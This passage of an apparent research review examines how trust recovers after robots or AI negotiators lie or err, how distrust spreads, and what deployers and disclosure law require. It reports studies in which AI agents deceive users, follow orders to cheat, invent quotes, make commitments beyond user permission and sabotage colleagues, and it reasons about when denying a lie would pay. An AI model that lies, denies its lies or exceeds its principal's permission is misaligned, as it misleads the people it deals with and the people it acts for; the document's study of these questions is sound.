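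But denial is risky, because proof may turn up later. In a second study, Kim and colleagues presented evidence of the applicant's guilt or innocence after she had responded. When the evidence showed that she was guilty, people trusted her more if she had apologised than if she had denied it. If the wholesaler treats a disproved denial as a second falsehood, trust drops to 0.06. That may be too harsh, since an honest agent that hadn't noticed its mistake would also deny it.

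On these numbers, an agent that had lied and cared only about being trusted would do better on average to deny the lie whenever the chance of proof was below about 50 per cent. The incentive to deny is therefore strongest for lies that customers can least easily check, such as a false claim about the seller's lowest price.

### What each response is meant to change

Esterwood (2023), in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*, proposes that apologies encourage people to forgive, denials misinform them, explanations inform them, and promises encourage them to forget. The first four examples in the table come from a simulated warehouse in which a robot picked the wrong boxes, described in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robots who goof*. The example in the last row, on compensation, is made up.

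| Response | Example | What it should change |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I got the wrong box" | Resentment about the violation |
| Denial | "I picked the correct box so something else must have gone wrong" | Who or what gets the blame |
| Explanation | "I see that was the wrong serial number" | Understanding of the cause |
| Promise | "I'll do better next time" | Expectations of future conduct |
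| Compensation | "We have refunded the difference" | The size of the loss |

Apologies, explanations and amends overlap. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six things that an apology can contain: regret, an explanation, acceptance of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise and a request for forgiveness. Experiments on "apologies" may therefore have tested quite different messages.

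Attempts to repair trust in a machine don't help much on average. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, which pooled 22 studies of robots with 3,763 participants and compared attempts to repair trust with making no attempt. Apologies and explanations did best, but Esterwood called the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful". A small average could still hide responses that help in some situations and do harm in others.

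The machine's appearance may also matter. In the warehouse study (164 participants), people rated a human-like robot's integrity lower than a mechanical-looking one's after the same apology, denial or promise. If this also applies to chatbots, the human manner that makes them persuasive could make their apologies less convincing.

### Apologising for a broken promise

*I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) tested apologies and denials with a robot that broke its word. Eighty-two people played a ten-round shooting game against Echo, a small humanoid robot. Echo promised not to use a power-up that would freeze the participant's spaceship for 15 seconds, then used it in the next round. It exclaimed to some participants that it had hit the wrong button, and cheered "Yes! You're immobilized!" to others. After the round, it either apologised and said it would not happen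 again, or denied having pushed the button.

In the next round, participants received their own power-up, which they could use to freeze Echo or to blast asteroids for points. Freezing Echo earned them about 32 fewer points on average, so those who did it were often giving up points to get even, like responders who refuse a low offer in the ultimatum game. When Echo had cheered, 60 per cent froze it if it then denied everything and 30 per cent if it apologised. When it had said it had pressed the wrong button, 29 per cent froze it after a denial and 14 per cent after an apology.

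The trust ratings at the end of the game were more like the results for the tax accountant. After the supposed slip, Echo scored 3.54 out of 7 if it had apologised and 2.73 if it had denied it, a large difference (0.89 standard deviations). After the deliberate betrayal, the denial scored slightly higher than the apology, but the difference could be due to chance. Overall, the match between violation and response explained about 5 per cent of the variation in trust.

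A denial after a deliberate betrayal therefore provoked the most retaliation but not the lowest trust. Sebo and colleagues suggest that people retaliated impulsively and gave a more considered judgement later. The groups were also small, with 20 or 21 people each, so the 60 per cent who retaliated were 12 people.

Participants had just heard Echo react to pushing the button, so its denials were hard to believe. Yet those who heard it cheer were more convinced it had lied if it apologised (6.50 out of 7) than if it denied everything (5.05). The apology included the admission "I promised I wouldn't, and I did." Without that, some people may have wondered whether the robot was malfunctioning.

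### A robot that admits it lied

*Lying About Lying* (Rogers, Webber and Howard, 2023) comes closest to testing an apology from a lying negotiator. In an online driving simulation, 341 participants read that they were rushing a friend to hospital and that the friend would die if they took too long. As they set off, the car's robotic assistant told them its sensors had detected police ahead and advised them to stay under the 20 mph limit. When they arrived, they learned that there had been no police, and the scenario had them ask the assistant why it had given false information.

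The assistant replied in one of five ways. In three of them, it admitted the deception. In the basic version, it said "I am sorry that I deceived you." In the emotional version, it apologised "from the bottom of my heart" and asked for forgiveness. In the explanatory version, it said that it had expected the driver's emotional state to make them reckless, and had concluded that deceiving them was the best way to slow them down. In the other two replies, the assistant did not admit the deception. It either said only "I am sorry" or ignored the question and announced that the driver had arrived.

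Participants rated their trust before the drive and again after the reply. No reply fully restored trust. The bare "I am sorry" restored the most, more than any reply that admitted the lie. Among participants the assistant had told about the deception, the explanation restored the most trust.

All the participants knew the information was false, but only some knew it was a lie. The rest could assume a sensor had failed, as people tend to do with machines. The bare apology let them treat the lie as a mistake, and apologies work for mistakes. This fits the reasoning of Kim and colleagues, although here the admission also revealed a lie that people might never have suspected.

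Participants had only the assistant's word for what had happened, so the study doesn't show that a company should apologise vaguely after its negotiator lies. A wholesaler who has phoned the rival distributor already knows that the quote was invented, and won't mistake the lie for a sensor failure on hearing "I am sorry". Testing that situation would have required a group that learned about the deception from someone else and then heard the bare apology.

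The explanation may not work for a negotiator either. The assistant could say that it had lied to keep the driver safe, and *What Happens When a Robot Lies to You?* (Rogers, 2024) likewise concentrates on robots that lie to benefit others. But an AI negotiator that explained itself truthfully would have to say that it invented the quote to get a lower price, which would show the wholesaler that the agent was competent and working against them.

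The experiment also measured trust by questionnaire, after an imaginary emergency. If the five groups were about equal in size, each had about 68 people, too few to reliably detect differences much smaller than half a standard deviation. The ranking of the replies is therefore less certain than the general finding that admitting a lie made trust harder to repair.

### Explaining and owning up

An explanation can help trust recover even when it does little to reduce the initial drop. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate that refused to help halfway through. It told half of them "I'm busy" and the other half that it first had to help someone leave the building. Trust fell by about the same amount in both groups, from 8.1 to 4.3 out of 10 without the explanation and from 8.0 to 4.7 with it. By the end of the game,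 trust had returned to 7.9 among those given the explanation but only to 6.2 among the others.

A longer questionnaire gave a less encouraging result. Trust scores started a little above 70 in both groups and fell during the experiment, by 5.8 points with the explanation and 6.4 without it. Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the fall without the explanation was statistically significant, but the two falls are almost the same size.

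The robot's explanation was true, and it had good reason to refuse. But participants could not see the person it was helping, so a false explanation would presumably have worked just as well. A customer who is told that an agent quoted the wrong price because of "a supplier update" cannot check the explanation either.

Acknowledging a failure may help too. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people solve puzzles with a robot that sometimes froze, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up. The robot then either carried on as if nothing had happened, apologised for a possible problem without identifying it, or said exactly what had gone wrong and tried to correct it where it could. People trusted the robot more when it acknowledged misplacing a piece or failing to pick one up, but acknowledging a freeze made no significant difference.

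Surprisingly, the vague acknowledgement restored about as much trust as the full explanation and correction. Participants may have mainly wanted to know that the robot had detected its error. That makes sense after a clumsy mistake, but a negotiator that invents a quote has lied, and apologising for "any possible inaccuracy" would present the lie as a mistake.

In *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), 162 people saw conversations in which a chatbot gave biased career advice, got a reservation time wrong or cited an article that did not exist. They then compared apologies in pairs and chose the one they preferred. Each apology was a plain "I'm sorry", an explanation of the error or an expression of empathy. Participants generally preferred explanations, but favoured empathy after the biased advice. They had no clear preference after the made-up citation, although they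 considered it serious.

A made-up citation resembles an invented quote because both are specific, checkable and used to support the chatbot's claim. But the chatbot in the example had no motive to deceive, and every apology came with a successful correction. Participants also chose the apology they preferred for a fictional user, so the study does not show whether any of them would have trusted the chatbot again.

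Ashktorab and colleagues also discuss whether a chatbot can apologise at all. They draw on the philosopher Nick Smith, who lists twelve features of a full apology, including an acceptance of responsibility, sincere intentions, appropriate emotions and a commitment to reform. A chatbot can express all of these in words, but whether it can have the intentions or emotions is disputed. The researchers therefore suggest that its words may be "quasi-apologies", or that users may imagine them to be real ones.

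In practice, a promise to reform is the hardest part of an apology for an AI negotiator to keep. Apologizing in one chat usually doesn't change the agent's training or instructions, so it may tell the next customer the same lie. An apology from the company is more informative, provided it says what it has changed, because the company can change the agent.

### When it happens again

Words seem to repair less trust when the violations continue, but the evidence is weaker than the best-known paper's title suggests. In *Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), people worked with a robot that repeatedly made mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise to improve. The experiment involved 240 participants and three mistakes (University of Michigan School of Information, *Robot*, 2023). No response fully restored people's view of the robot's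 trustworthiness, ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises did restore their view of its goodwill. Denials worked worst on every measure.

Esterwood and Robert measured trustworthiness only once, after all three mistakes, so this experiment can't show that the responses worked at first and then lost their effect. In another experiment, they measured trust after each mistake, and the responses made a significant difference only after the second, which does not look like a steady decline. It is safer to conclude that the responses did not make up for three mistakes than that the third apology was weaker than the first.

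Nothing the robot said should have fully restored people's opinion of its ability, because a robot that gets three boxes out of ten wrong is less able than one that gets them all right.

Promises carry an extra risk because the next failure breaks them. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite one experiment in which a promise to improve raised trust more than an explanation did. In another, when the robot failed again, trust fell further if it had made a promise after the first failure than if it had not responded. If a robot that fails a quarter of the time promises not to fail again, it has a 58 per cent chance (1 − 0.75³) of breaking that promise within three attempts.

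An AI negotiator that promises to stop inventing quotes would face the same problem if its instructions still rewarded it for low prices. The promise might not help even temporarily, since Schweitzer and colleagues found that a new promise did little for people who had already heard two false ones.

### Paying people back

Compensation deals with the loss directly, but experiments have tested it less than apologies. Ashktorab and colleagues cite research in which compensation alone left people more satisfied at first, while an apology with an acknowledgement and an explanation produced more trust and willingness to return. Sebo and colleagues cite research in which apologies between people worked better when they came with more substantial amends. These findings suggest that a company should offer both an apology and compensation, although neither finding involved a negotiator that had lied.

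Refunds also cost money, so they can be better evidence of good intentions than words, depending on who gets them. Suppose a company's agent uses an invented quote to gain $200 from each of three suppliers, and one of them finds out and complains. If the company repays only that supplier, it keeps $400 and has no financial reason to stop. If it searches its records and repays all three, it keeps nothing. The supplier who complained receives $200 either way, but only repaying all three is good evidence that the company doesn't want to profit from lies.

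### Restored trust and calibrated trust

Most studies of repair count a response as successful if it raises trust, but the machine may not be trustworthy. Trust is restored when it returns to its earlier level, and calibrated when it matches how the machine behaves. Restored trust is calibrated only if the earlier level was right and still is. A customer who began with trust of 0.95 in an agent that routinely invents quotes was wrong from the start, and an apology that brought their trust back to 0.95 would repeat the error.

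*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) shows how a response can preserve trust while leaving people worse off. In the experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to let a robot deliver medicine by itself or to steer it by hand. After each failure, the robot gave an explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial. The researchers used 16 people's choices to estimate how likely each person was to move between a high-trust and a low-trust state.

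| After this event | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, then denial | 88% | 0% |
| Failure, then short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, then long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, then apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Successful delivery | 100% | 21% |

Denial was the best way to keep trust high. Of the verbal responses, a long explanation, which also described how staff were fixing the problem, was the best at rebuilding it, but one successful delivery was about twice as likely to rebuild trust. These estimates come from very few people, and the model behind them allows only two levels of trust.

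The scoring rules also make it possible to work out how much trust the robot deserved. Participants earned 50 points when it succeeded by itself, lost 100 when it failed and earned 30 for steering it by hand. The robot succeeded 75 per cent of the time, so sending it out alone was worth:

0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points

That is 17.5 points less than steering it. The robot would have needed a success rate of about 87 per cent to be worth sending alone, yet people in the high-trust state let it go alone at least 91 per cent of the time. The denials that kept them in that state repaired trust but lowered participants' scores. Steering took some effort, which the score did not include, so a few people may have had good reason to avoid it.

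Mangalindan and colleagues do not recommend denial when the robot is at fault. Even a sincere apology or an accurate explanation can raise trust too far if the machine is still unreliable. Partly to avoid this, Webb and colleagues suggest aiming for trust that is "good enough" to keep working together. That aim makes more sense for a firefighting team, which can't stop to choose another robot, than for a customer who has caught a negotiator lying and can usually buy elsewhere.

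A better test of a response is whether it helps people distinguish a machine that has changed from one that hasn't. Suppose that trust in a company's agent falls to 0.33 after a lie. The company then fixes some copies, which now deserve a trust level of 0.8. The others are unchanged and still deserve 0.33. If the same apology raises trust in all of them to 0.7, a typical repair study would report a large success. Customers would trust the fixed copies nearly as much as they should, but the others more than twice as much as they should.

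If every copy of an AI negotiator apologises, the apology cannot help customers tell which copies have been fixed. Language models apologise easily, so good wording is poor evidence of a fix. The company would help more by letting customers contact a rival to confirm any quote the agent attributes to it, because an agent that still invented quotes would soon be caught. Trust in the fixed copies would probably return more slowly than after a moving apology, but customers would have evidence to support it.

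## Does distrust spread to the person represented and to other AI systems?

A customer who catches an AI negotiator inventing a quote will probably trust that agent less. They may also trust the company behind it less and be warier of other companies' chatbots. A change of trust in anyone or anything other than the offender is called spillover. The experiments below concern unfair offers, hacking, mistakes over welfare benefits and sabotage in an office. None measured spillover after people discovered an AI negotiator's lie, so the evidence here is indirect.

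### Unfair offers on someone's behalf

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States how appropriate it is for a language model to make certain decisions about money that someone has delegated to it. Participants chose from four answers, scored from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). They earned a bonus if they gave the most common answer, so their ratings show what they thought other people would find acceptable.

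The British participants rated how appropriate each split was in a dictator game, in which one player divides £10 and the other must accept the division. They considered an even split the most appropriate choice for both a person and a model. But they rated eight of the eleven possible splits as less appropriate when a model had chosen them. The largest gap was 0.21, for the split that gave the recipient £4. That is less than a third of the distance between two neighbouring answers on the rating scale.

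Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people dislike ungenerous machines, and the gap was larger on average for low offers than for high ones. But the rating of an even split also fell by 0.20, almost as much as the rating of a £4 offer, so some participants may have objected to handing the decision to a machine at all. If so, people who delegate could lose some goodwill even if their agent behaves perfectly.

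The American participants rated how appropriate it is to refuse an offer in an ultimatum game. For offers below half, their ratings did not differ significantly between offers from a person and offers from that person's model. Niszczota and Antoniou take this to mean that people do not want to punish someone for delegating to an ungenerous machine. More precisely, people do not want to punish them any more than someone who makes a low offer directly. Delegating did not make refusal seem less appropriate either. People may be more lenient when they play for money, as Fu and colleagues' participants were when an AI's earnings could go to someone else.

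Participants also thought it more acceptable to refuse an offer of more than half if a model had made it. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that participants saw such an offer as unfair to the person the model represented. But refusing it would not help that person, who would get nothing instead of a small share. Perhaps some participants thought the model had made a mistake that its user would want to undo.

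### Who gets the blame for a lie

When an AI negotiator lies, the person it represents may have ordered the lie, set a goal that lying would serve, or known nothing about it. The other side usually can't tell which, because they see only the lie.

A vague goal may shift some blame to the agent. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which one party gave an instruction and the other carried out a hack. When the instruction was less complete, participants blamed the hacking party more, whether it was the human or the AI. If people judge negotiations in the same way, they might blame a company that only tells its agent to "get costs down" less than the agent that invents a quote. But the experiment compared blame between the two parties, so people could still blame the company a good deal.

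Other research suggests that companies get most of the blame. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) cites studies in which people blamed service robots less than the firms that deployed them. It also describes a 513-person experiment by Stuart and Kneer in which people blamed an AI less than a human or a corporation for a harmful decision. Stuart and Kneer argue that people look for a human to hold responsible when harm occurs. However, *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) cites research in which a brand's reputation suffered less when an algorithm caused harm than when a person did. These findings are compatible, since a company may get more blame than its robot but less than if an employee had done the same thing.

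That leniency may be a mistake when the lie was told for profit. Suppose 70 per cent of companies give their agents neutral instructions, 20 per cent put them under business pressure and 10 per cent tell them to lie. These shares are invented, but the lying rates in the table are those of the more dishonest group of models in KnownLieBench, the customer-service test described earlier. The 2 per cent figure is roughly the upper limit without pressure.

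| Company's instructions | Share of companies | Conversations with a lie | Probability after one lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70% | 2% | 8% |
| Business pressure | 20% | 38% | 42% |
| Told to lie | 10% | 91% | 50% |

A customer who catches one lie should then think there is a 92 per cent chance that the company ordered it or created the pressure for it, so blaming the AI would be a poor excuse.

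The excuse is more plausible if agents often lie without encouragement. *Trilemma* (2026) tested agents acting for users in situations where honesty, confidentiality and finishing the task conflicted. All nine models did things nobody had asked for, such as deceiving people or making commitments without the user's permission. In the main version of the test, 9 of 20 agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol were deceptive. If agents with neutral instructions lied that often, one lie would raise the chance that the company had ordered it from 10 to only 19 per cent. The rate is probably lower in ordinary bargaining, because the researchers designed the conflict to tempt the agents, but negotiators do often have something to keep confidential, such as the highest price their client would pay.

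The people these agents represent may not know about the lies either. The agents usually got the outcome the user preferred and gave plausible explanations, so the user had little reason to check. In one run, an agent working for "Carol" promised a colleague access to steering-group meetings that Carol did not attend. A colleague who relied on that promise would probably be annoyed with Carol, even though she never made it. What she does after finding out would be better evidence of her honesty than the promise. The colleague has little reason to distrust her if she corrects it, but good reason if she benefits from it and says nothing.

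### Why delegation may lead to more lies

If delegating to AI made lying more common, people would have reason to be more suspicious of those who bargain through it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a game in which people reported ten die rolls that only they could see. They earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on, so an honest person could expect 35 cents and someone who always reported a 6 would get 60. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reporting to a machine in one of three ways.

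| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | about 95% |
| Telling the machine what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Choosing example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study, the results were almost the same among people who chose to delegate. Köbis and colleagues attribute them to the moral discomfort of cheating. Someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" has to admit to themselves that they are asking for a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine.

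The dial resembles the instruction a negotiating agent is likely to get, such as "find me the lowest price". But the 15 per cent figure does not mean that 85 per cent of people would want their delegate to lie, because misreporting the die rolls was the only way to make more money from them, whereas a negotiator can get a better price by being patient or asking several sellers. The experiment does show that people ask for more dishonesty when they don't have to spell it out, and the user of a negotiating agent can profit from an invented quote without ever requesting one.

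People who wrote instructions in ordinary language were more restrained. About a quarter of the 390 participants' instructions asked for some cheating, and participants did not request significantly more cheating from machines than from human agents. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, participants intended machines to declare 82.9 per cent of the income, slightly less than the 85.0 per cent they intended for human agents.

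The agents differed much more in how they responded. Human agents carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible across the two tasks, even though refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 95 per cent of these instructions in the die game and about 60 per cent in the tax task.

The models in that study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, but the 91 per cent rate in KnownLieBench shows that many newer ones obey such orders too. Köbis and colleagues found that adding an explicit ban on false reports to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating the most, while general reminders about fairness and integrity reduced it less. However, a user who wants the agent to lie is unlikely to add the ban.

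People can also get a dishonest agent without giving it any instructions. In a supplementary study, participants chose between agents after seeing what each had reported in the past. They preferred the dishonest ones, and were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human. If shoppers choose agents by how much money the agents save them, they may also end up favouring those that bluff the most.

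### Bluffing by proxy

The die game involved no bargaining, but an earlier set of studies asked about it. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) asked some people to imagine negotiating for something important, such as a house or a car, and others to imagine programming an agent to do it for them. Participants then rated a list of tactics, which included overt lies, withholding information and feigned anger, according to USC Viterbi's *When Bots Do the Negotiating* (2020). There were 741 participants, according to Young's *We're more willing to use deceptive tactics* (2020).

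Participants endorsed deceptive tactics more when an agent would use them than when they would negotiate themselves. This was mainly true of people with little negotiating experience, since experienced negotiators were comfortable with such tactics in either case. This was surprising because de Melo and colleagues had found that people who programmed an agent treated others more fairly than people who dealt with them directly. Both findings could be right, since someone might want a fair price and still be happy for the agent to bluff to get it.

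Neither result shows that machines in particular encourage deception. Mell and colleagues compared programming an agent with negotiating in person, but did not test a human representative such as a lawyer. In the die game, people asked human and machine agents for similar amounts of cheating, so the extra willingness to deceive may come from having any intermediary.

Bad experiences in negotiations also affect people's willingness to deceive. In the second study, people who described their past negotiations more negatively were more willing to use deceptive tactics. Bad experiences could make people less honest, or less honest people could have worse negotiations. The third study provides better evidence because the researchers controlled the experience. According to Young, 190 participants chose tactics for their agent, bargained for ten minutes with a bot, and then chose again. Those who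 had faced a tough, competitive bot became more willing to deceive, and those who had faced a fair one became less willing. It made no difference whether the bot was pleasant or nasty.

None of the bots deceived anyone, so the study cannot show how people respond to discovering a lie. But if ten minutes of honest, hard bargaining made people more willing to have their agent lie, being cheated might well do the same. Those lies would then harm whoever bargained with that agent next, who might have done nothing wrong.

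### From one algorithm to another

People also generalise from one AI to others. In 13 studies with 3,724 participants in total, Longoni and colleagues examined how people react to news of a failure in public services. Participants in one study read an article about a disabled woman in Arkansas who suddenly lost many of her home care hours. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision and others that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm or person doing the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

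Differences of half a point to one point appeared in most of the studies, including one with people who worked or had trained in computing. People who read about an algorithm's failure also said they would be less likely to apply for benefits that their own state calculated with an algorithm. In another study, participants read that a county police department's system for preventing child abuse had failed. They then rated their trust in a different police department, in Rhode Island, at 2.52 out of 7 if it used an algorithm, compared with 4.02 if both departments relied on a person.

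In the main studies, every group read about a failure, so some of the difference may reflect how people already felt about algorithms. When Longoni and colleagues told participants that states used different contractors, whose algorithms had very little in common, the rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, which was not significantly different from the rating for a person. This partly answers the concern, because the information should not have lowered the rating so much if people just disliked algorithms. However, telling participants that the algorithms were very different came close to telling them what to answer.

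The difference also disappeared when participants read that an official would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help. Oddly, people who scored well on a test of AI knowledge generalised as much as everyone else.

Longoni and colleagues think people generalise from one AI's errors to other AIs because algorithms all seem alike to them. In the four experiments of *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that people generalise more from an AI's errors than from a human's, but they think this is because people see AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes. If the first explanation is right, telling people that another company built this system should help limit spillover, whereas under the second it should help more to show that the system has improved since its last error.

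Where distrust spreads could depend on whether a story blames the AI or the company that used it. In another study by Longoni and colleagues, people who read that an algorithm had failed rated another algorithm's chance of failing at 5.14, while those who read that a brand had failed rated another brand's chance at 4.21. The headline "Chatbot lies to customers" might therefore reduce trust in other companies' chatbots more than "Dealership lies to customers" would reduce trust in other dealerships, even if both described the same event.

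### When the misconduct is deliberate

People may generalise differently from dishonesty than from mistakes such as benefit errors. The experiments by Manoli and colleagues come closer to dishonesty because they involve an assistant that harms its colleagues on purpose. It downloads malicious software at work so that it can use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. In a neutral version, it downloads ordinary software. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others like it were to behave immorally.

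In the first experiment, 720 participants answered questions about chatbot assistants or human personal assistants as a group. In the second, 684 participants read a story about an assistant called Ezal, then answered questions about AIs or humans in general. The table shows how much higher the ratings of immorality were after the sabotage story than after the neutral one.

| Who did it | Rise for the culprit | Rise for the group | Group's rise as a share of the culprit's |
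|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistant | 1.90 | 1.19 (chatbot assistants) | 63% |
| Human assistant | 2.63 | 0.82 (personal assistants) | 31% |
| Ezal, an AI | 2.79 | 1.10 (AIs in general) | 39% |
| Ezal, a human | 2.88 | 0.10 (humans in general) | 3% |

In the first experiment, the difference between the two groups' rises was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), so people may generalise about personal assistants nearly as much as about chatbots. The difference was clear in the second experiment, where one AI's sabotage damaged the reputation of all AIs but one human's sabotage had almost no effect on the reputation of humans in general.

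Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard in which people judge AIs more harshly, but AIs started with a much better reputation. After the neutral story, participants rated AIs in general at 2.51 for immorality and humans in general at 4.05. After the sabotage story, they rated AIs at 3.61 and humans at 4.15. The gap narrowed, but participants still thought AIs were less likely than humans to behave immorally.

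The experiments also measured opinions about a fictional office immediately after participants read about it. They don't show whether people would refuse to bargain with another AI or how long the bad impression would last.

### How far distrust should spread

Extending distrust from one AI agent to another is reasonable when both are copies of the same model with the same instructions, because they have the same tendency to lie. It is less reasonable when different companies built them. In KnownLieBench, eleven of the eighteen models lied frequently and six rarely lied, so a customer who caught one of the eleven and then avoided all eighteen would also avoid the six that rarely lied.

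Someone who knows nothing about the market should still generalise to some extent. The counting formula used earlier for the trust game can also estimate the chance that the next maker's model is a frequent liar, if we count models instead of returns. A person who has seen no models should put this chance at 1/2, then raise it to 2/3 if the first one turns out to be a frequent liar. Someone who already knew that 11 of 18 models were frequent liars would only go from 60 to 62 per cent after finding another. This may also explain part of the double standard, because many adults have little experience of AI agents but have met thousands of people, so one more dishonest person should barely change their view of people in general.

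Whom customers should distrust also depends on why the agent lied. If the company ordered the lie, customers should trust its human sales staff less too, since the staff may have similar orders, but customers have little reason to avoid another company that uses the same model. If the model lied without encouragement, customers should be warier of every company that uses it, but they have less reason to distrust the first company's staff.

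Customers can rarely apply this rule, because they can't see the chatbot's instructions and often don't know which model it runs on. Their distrust can spread too little as well as too far, since two shops' assistants may run on the same model despite having different names and personalities. A customer who catches one shop's "Quinn" lying and switches to a rival's "Alex" may be bargaining with the same model again.

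## What follows for deploying agents that negotiate for people?

A company that uses an AI negotiator has to decide whether the agent discloses that it is an AI, what it may say, what records it keeps, and what happens when someone proves that it lied. A person who uses an agent to sell a bicycle faces the same decisions, but the firm that built the agent has usually made most of them already. No experiment has compared negotiators under different rules and tracked what people did after discovering a lie, so advice to deployers has to combine evidence from related cases with law and some arithmetic.

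### Announcing the machine

European Union law has largely settled whether to disclose. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know, by the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with a machine. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list negotiating and concluding contracts among the tasks this covers. Under the guidelines, an agent should disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. The guidelines are not binding, but they show how regulators are likely to read the Act.

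The EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act did not change that date. The amendments, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Within Article 50, they delayed only the duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, until 2 December 2026, for systems already on the market. A provider that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or, for small firms, whichever is lower). Enforcement may take longer. In July, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) reported that most member states were not on track to set up the responsible authorities by the August deadline.

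The guidelines rule out vague notices that might help a shop's agent avoid the penalty for being an AI. "Services on this website use AI" is too general, and calling the agent an "assistant" is too ambiguous. If people and software share a conversation, the AI's messages need a notice unless a person has properly reviewed and sent them. An agent must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks. The rule doesn't cover exchanges between two machines if their output is not meant to reach a person, so two AI agents could negotiate without disclosing to each other that they are AIs.

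The duty to disclose that an agent is an AI falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. That includes a retailer that builds its own negotiator, but usually not one that buys it ready-made. A retailer that buys one should still check that the agent identifies itself as an AI, because customers who find out later will blame the retailer.

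American law varies by state. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity to encourage a sale, and a clear disclosure is enough to comply. A 2025 Maine law requires businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with a chatbot that they could reasonably mistake for a person. Utah requires disclosure in consumer transactions when the customer clearly asks. The Maine and Utah laws protect consumers, so they would probably not help a wholesaler bargaining with a retailer's agent.

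Where the law leaves a choice, disclosing that a negotiator is an AI costs the person it represents money. Players labelled as AI earned about 18 per cent less in the three-player game, and a small trader may wonder why honesty should be at their expense. There is still a moral case for disclosure, since the other side has good reasons to want the information, and a commercial one, since people who find out later seem to blame the organisation that hid the AI. The evidence for lower earnings comes from large experiments with real money. The evidence for this blame is weaker, as none of it comes from people who bargained again with the party that had deceived them.

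A deployer can at least tell clients about the penalty before they delegate, and let them take over when a deal matters to them. Naming the client early may also help, since participants in Fu and colleagues' experiment accepted more of an AI's unfair offers when a person might receive its earnings.

### Silence, bluffs and lies

An honest negotiator does not have to reveal everything. A seller who would accept $70 can ask for $100 and decline to discuss the lowest acceptable price. The seller becomes dishonest by saying something false, such as "I paid $90 for it myself", or by leaving out a fact that the buyer is entitled to know, such as a cracked frame.

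False claims about a negotiator's own limit are harder to classify. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact, but under an official comment, estimates of price and statements about what settlement a client would accept do not ordinarily count as statements of material fact. That convention works between professionals who both know it. A shopper who has never haggled with a retailer may take "this is the lowest I can go" literally, so there is a good case for barring agents from bluffing about their limits with consumers, even if a firm permits it with professional buyers.

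A claim can mislead more when no one outside the company can check it. The rules in the table are suggestions, and no experiment has tested them as a set.

| Statement | How the other side could check it | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| "We sent your refund on Monday" | Their bank account | Say it only if the payment record shows it |
| "Another supplier quoted $0.60" | Asking that supplier, or seeing the quote | Say it only if the quote is on file and the agent can show it |
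| "We will pay within 30 days" | Only by waiting | Say it only if the company is bound by it |
| "I can't go below $70" | No way to check | Don't state a limit, true or false |
| "This is a fair price" | No way to check, as it is an opinion | Give a comparison the buyer can look up |

The rule about limits has to cover true statements as well, so that an agent's refusal to discuss its limit doesn't reveal whether it has reached it. If an agent named its limit only when it had reached it, the other side could infer from any refusal that there was room to bargain.

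A firm that bars its agents from dishonest tactics such as false statements should expect to lose some money on individual deals, though nobody has measured the loss well. Permission to deceive did not help the bidding models in *Evolving Deception*, but the model trained for profit in *Used Car Salesbots?* became a better bargainer while becoming less honest.

Instructions alone may not be enough to stop the lies. Given the results of Köbis and colleagues, the ban on lying should be explicit, and users should not be able to delete it. The choice of model also matters, because models differ widely in how often they lie under business pressure. For claims about quotes, payments and stock, the company can also have ordinary software block any message that refers to a document that isn't on file. This would not catch misleading opinions or selective silence.

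None of this reticence should apply to the delegate's own client, who should hear about every offer that the other side makes.

### When does honesty pay?

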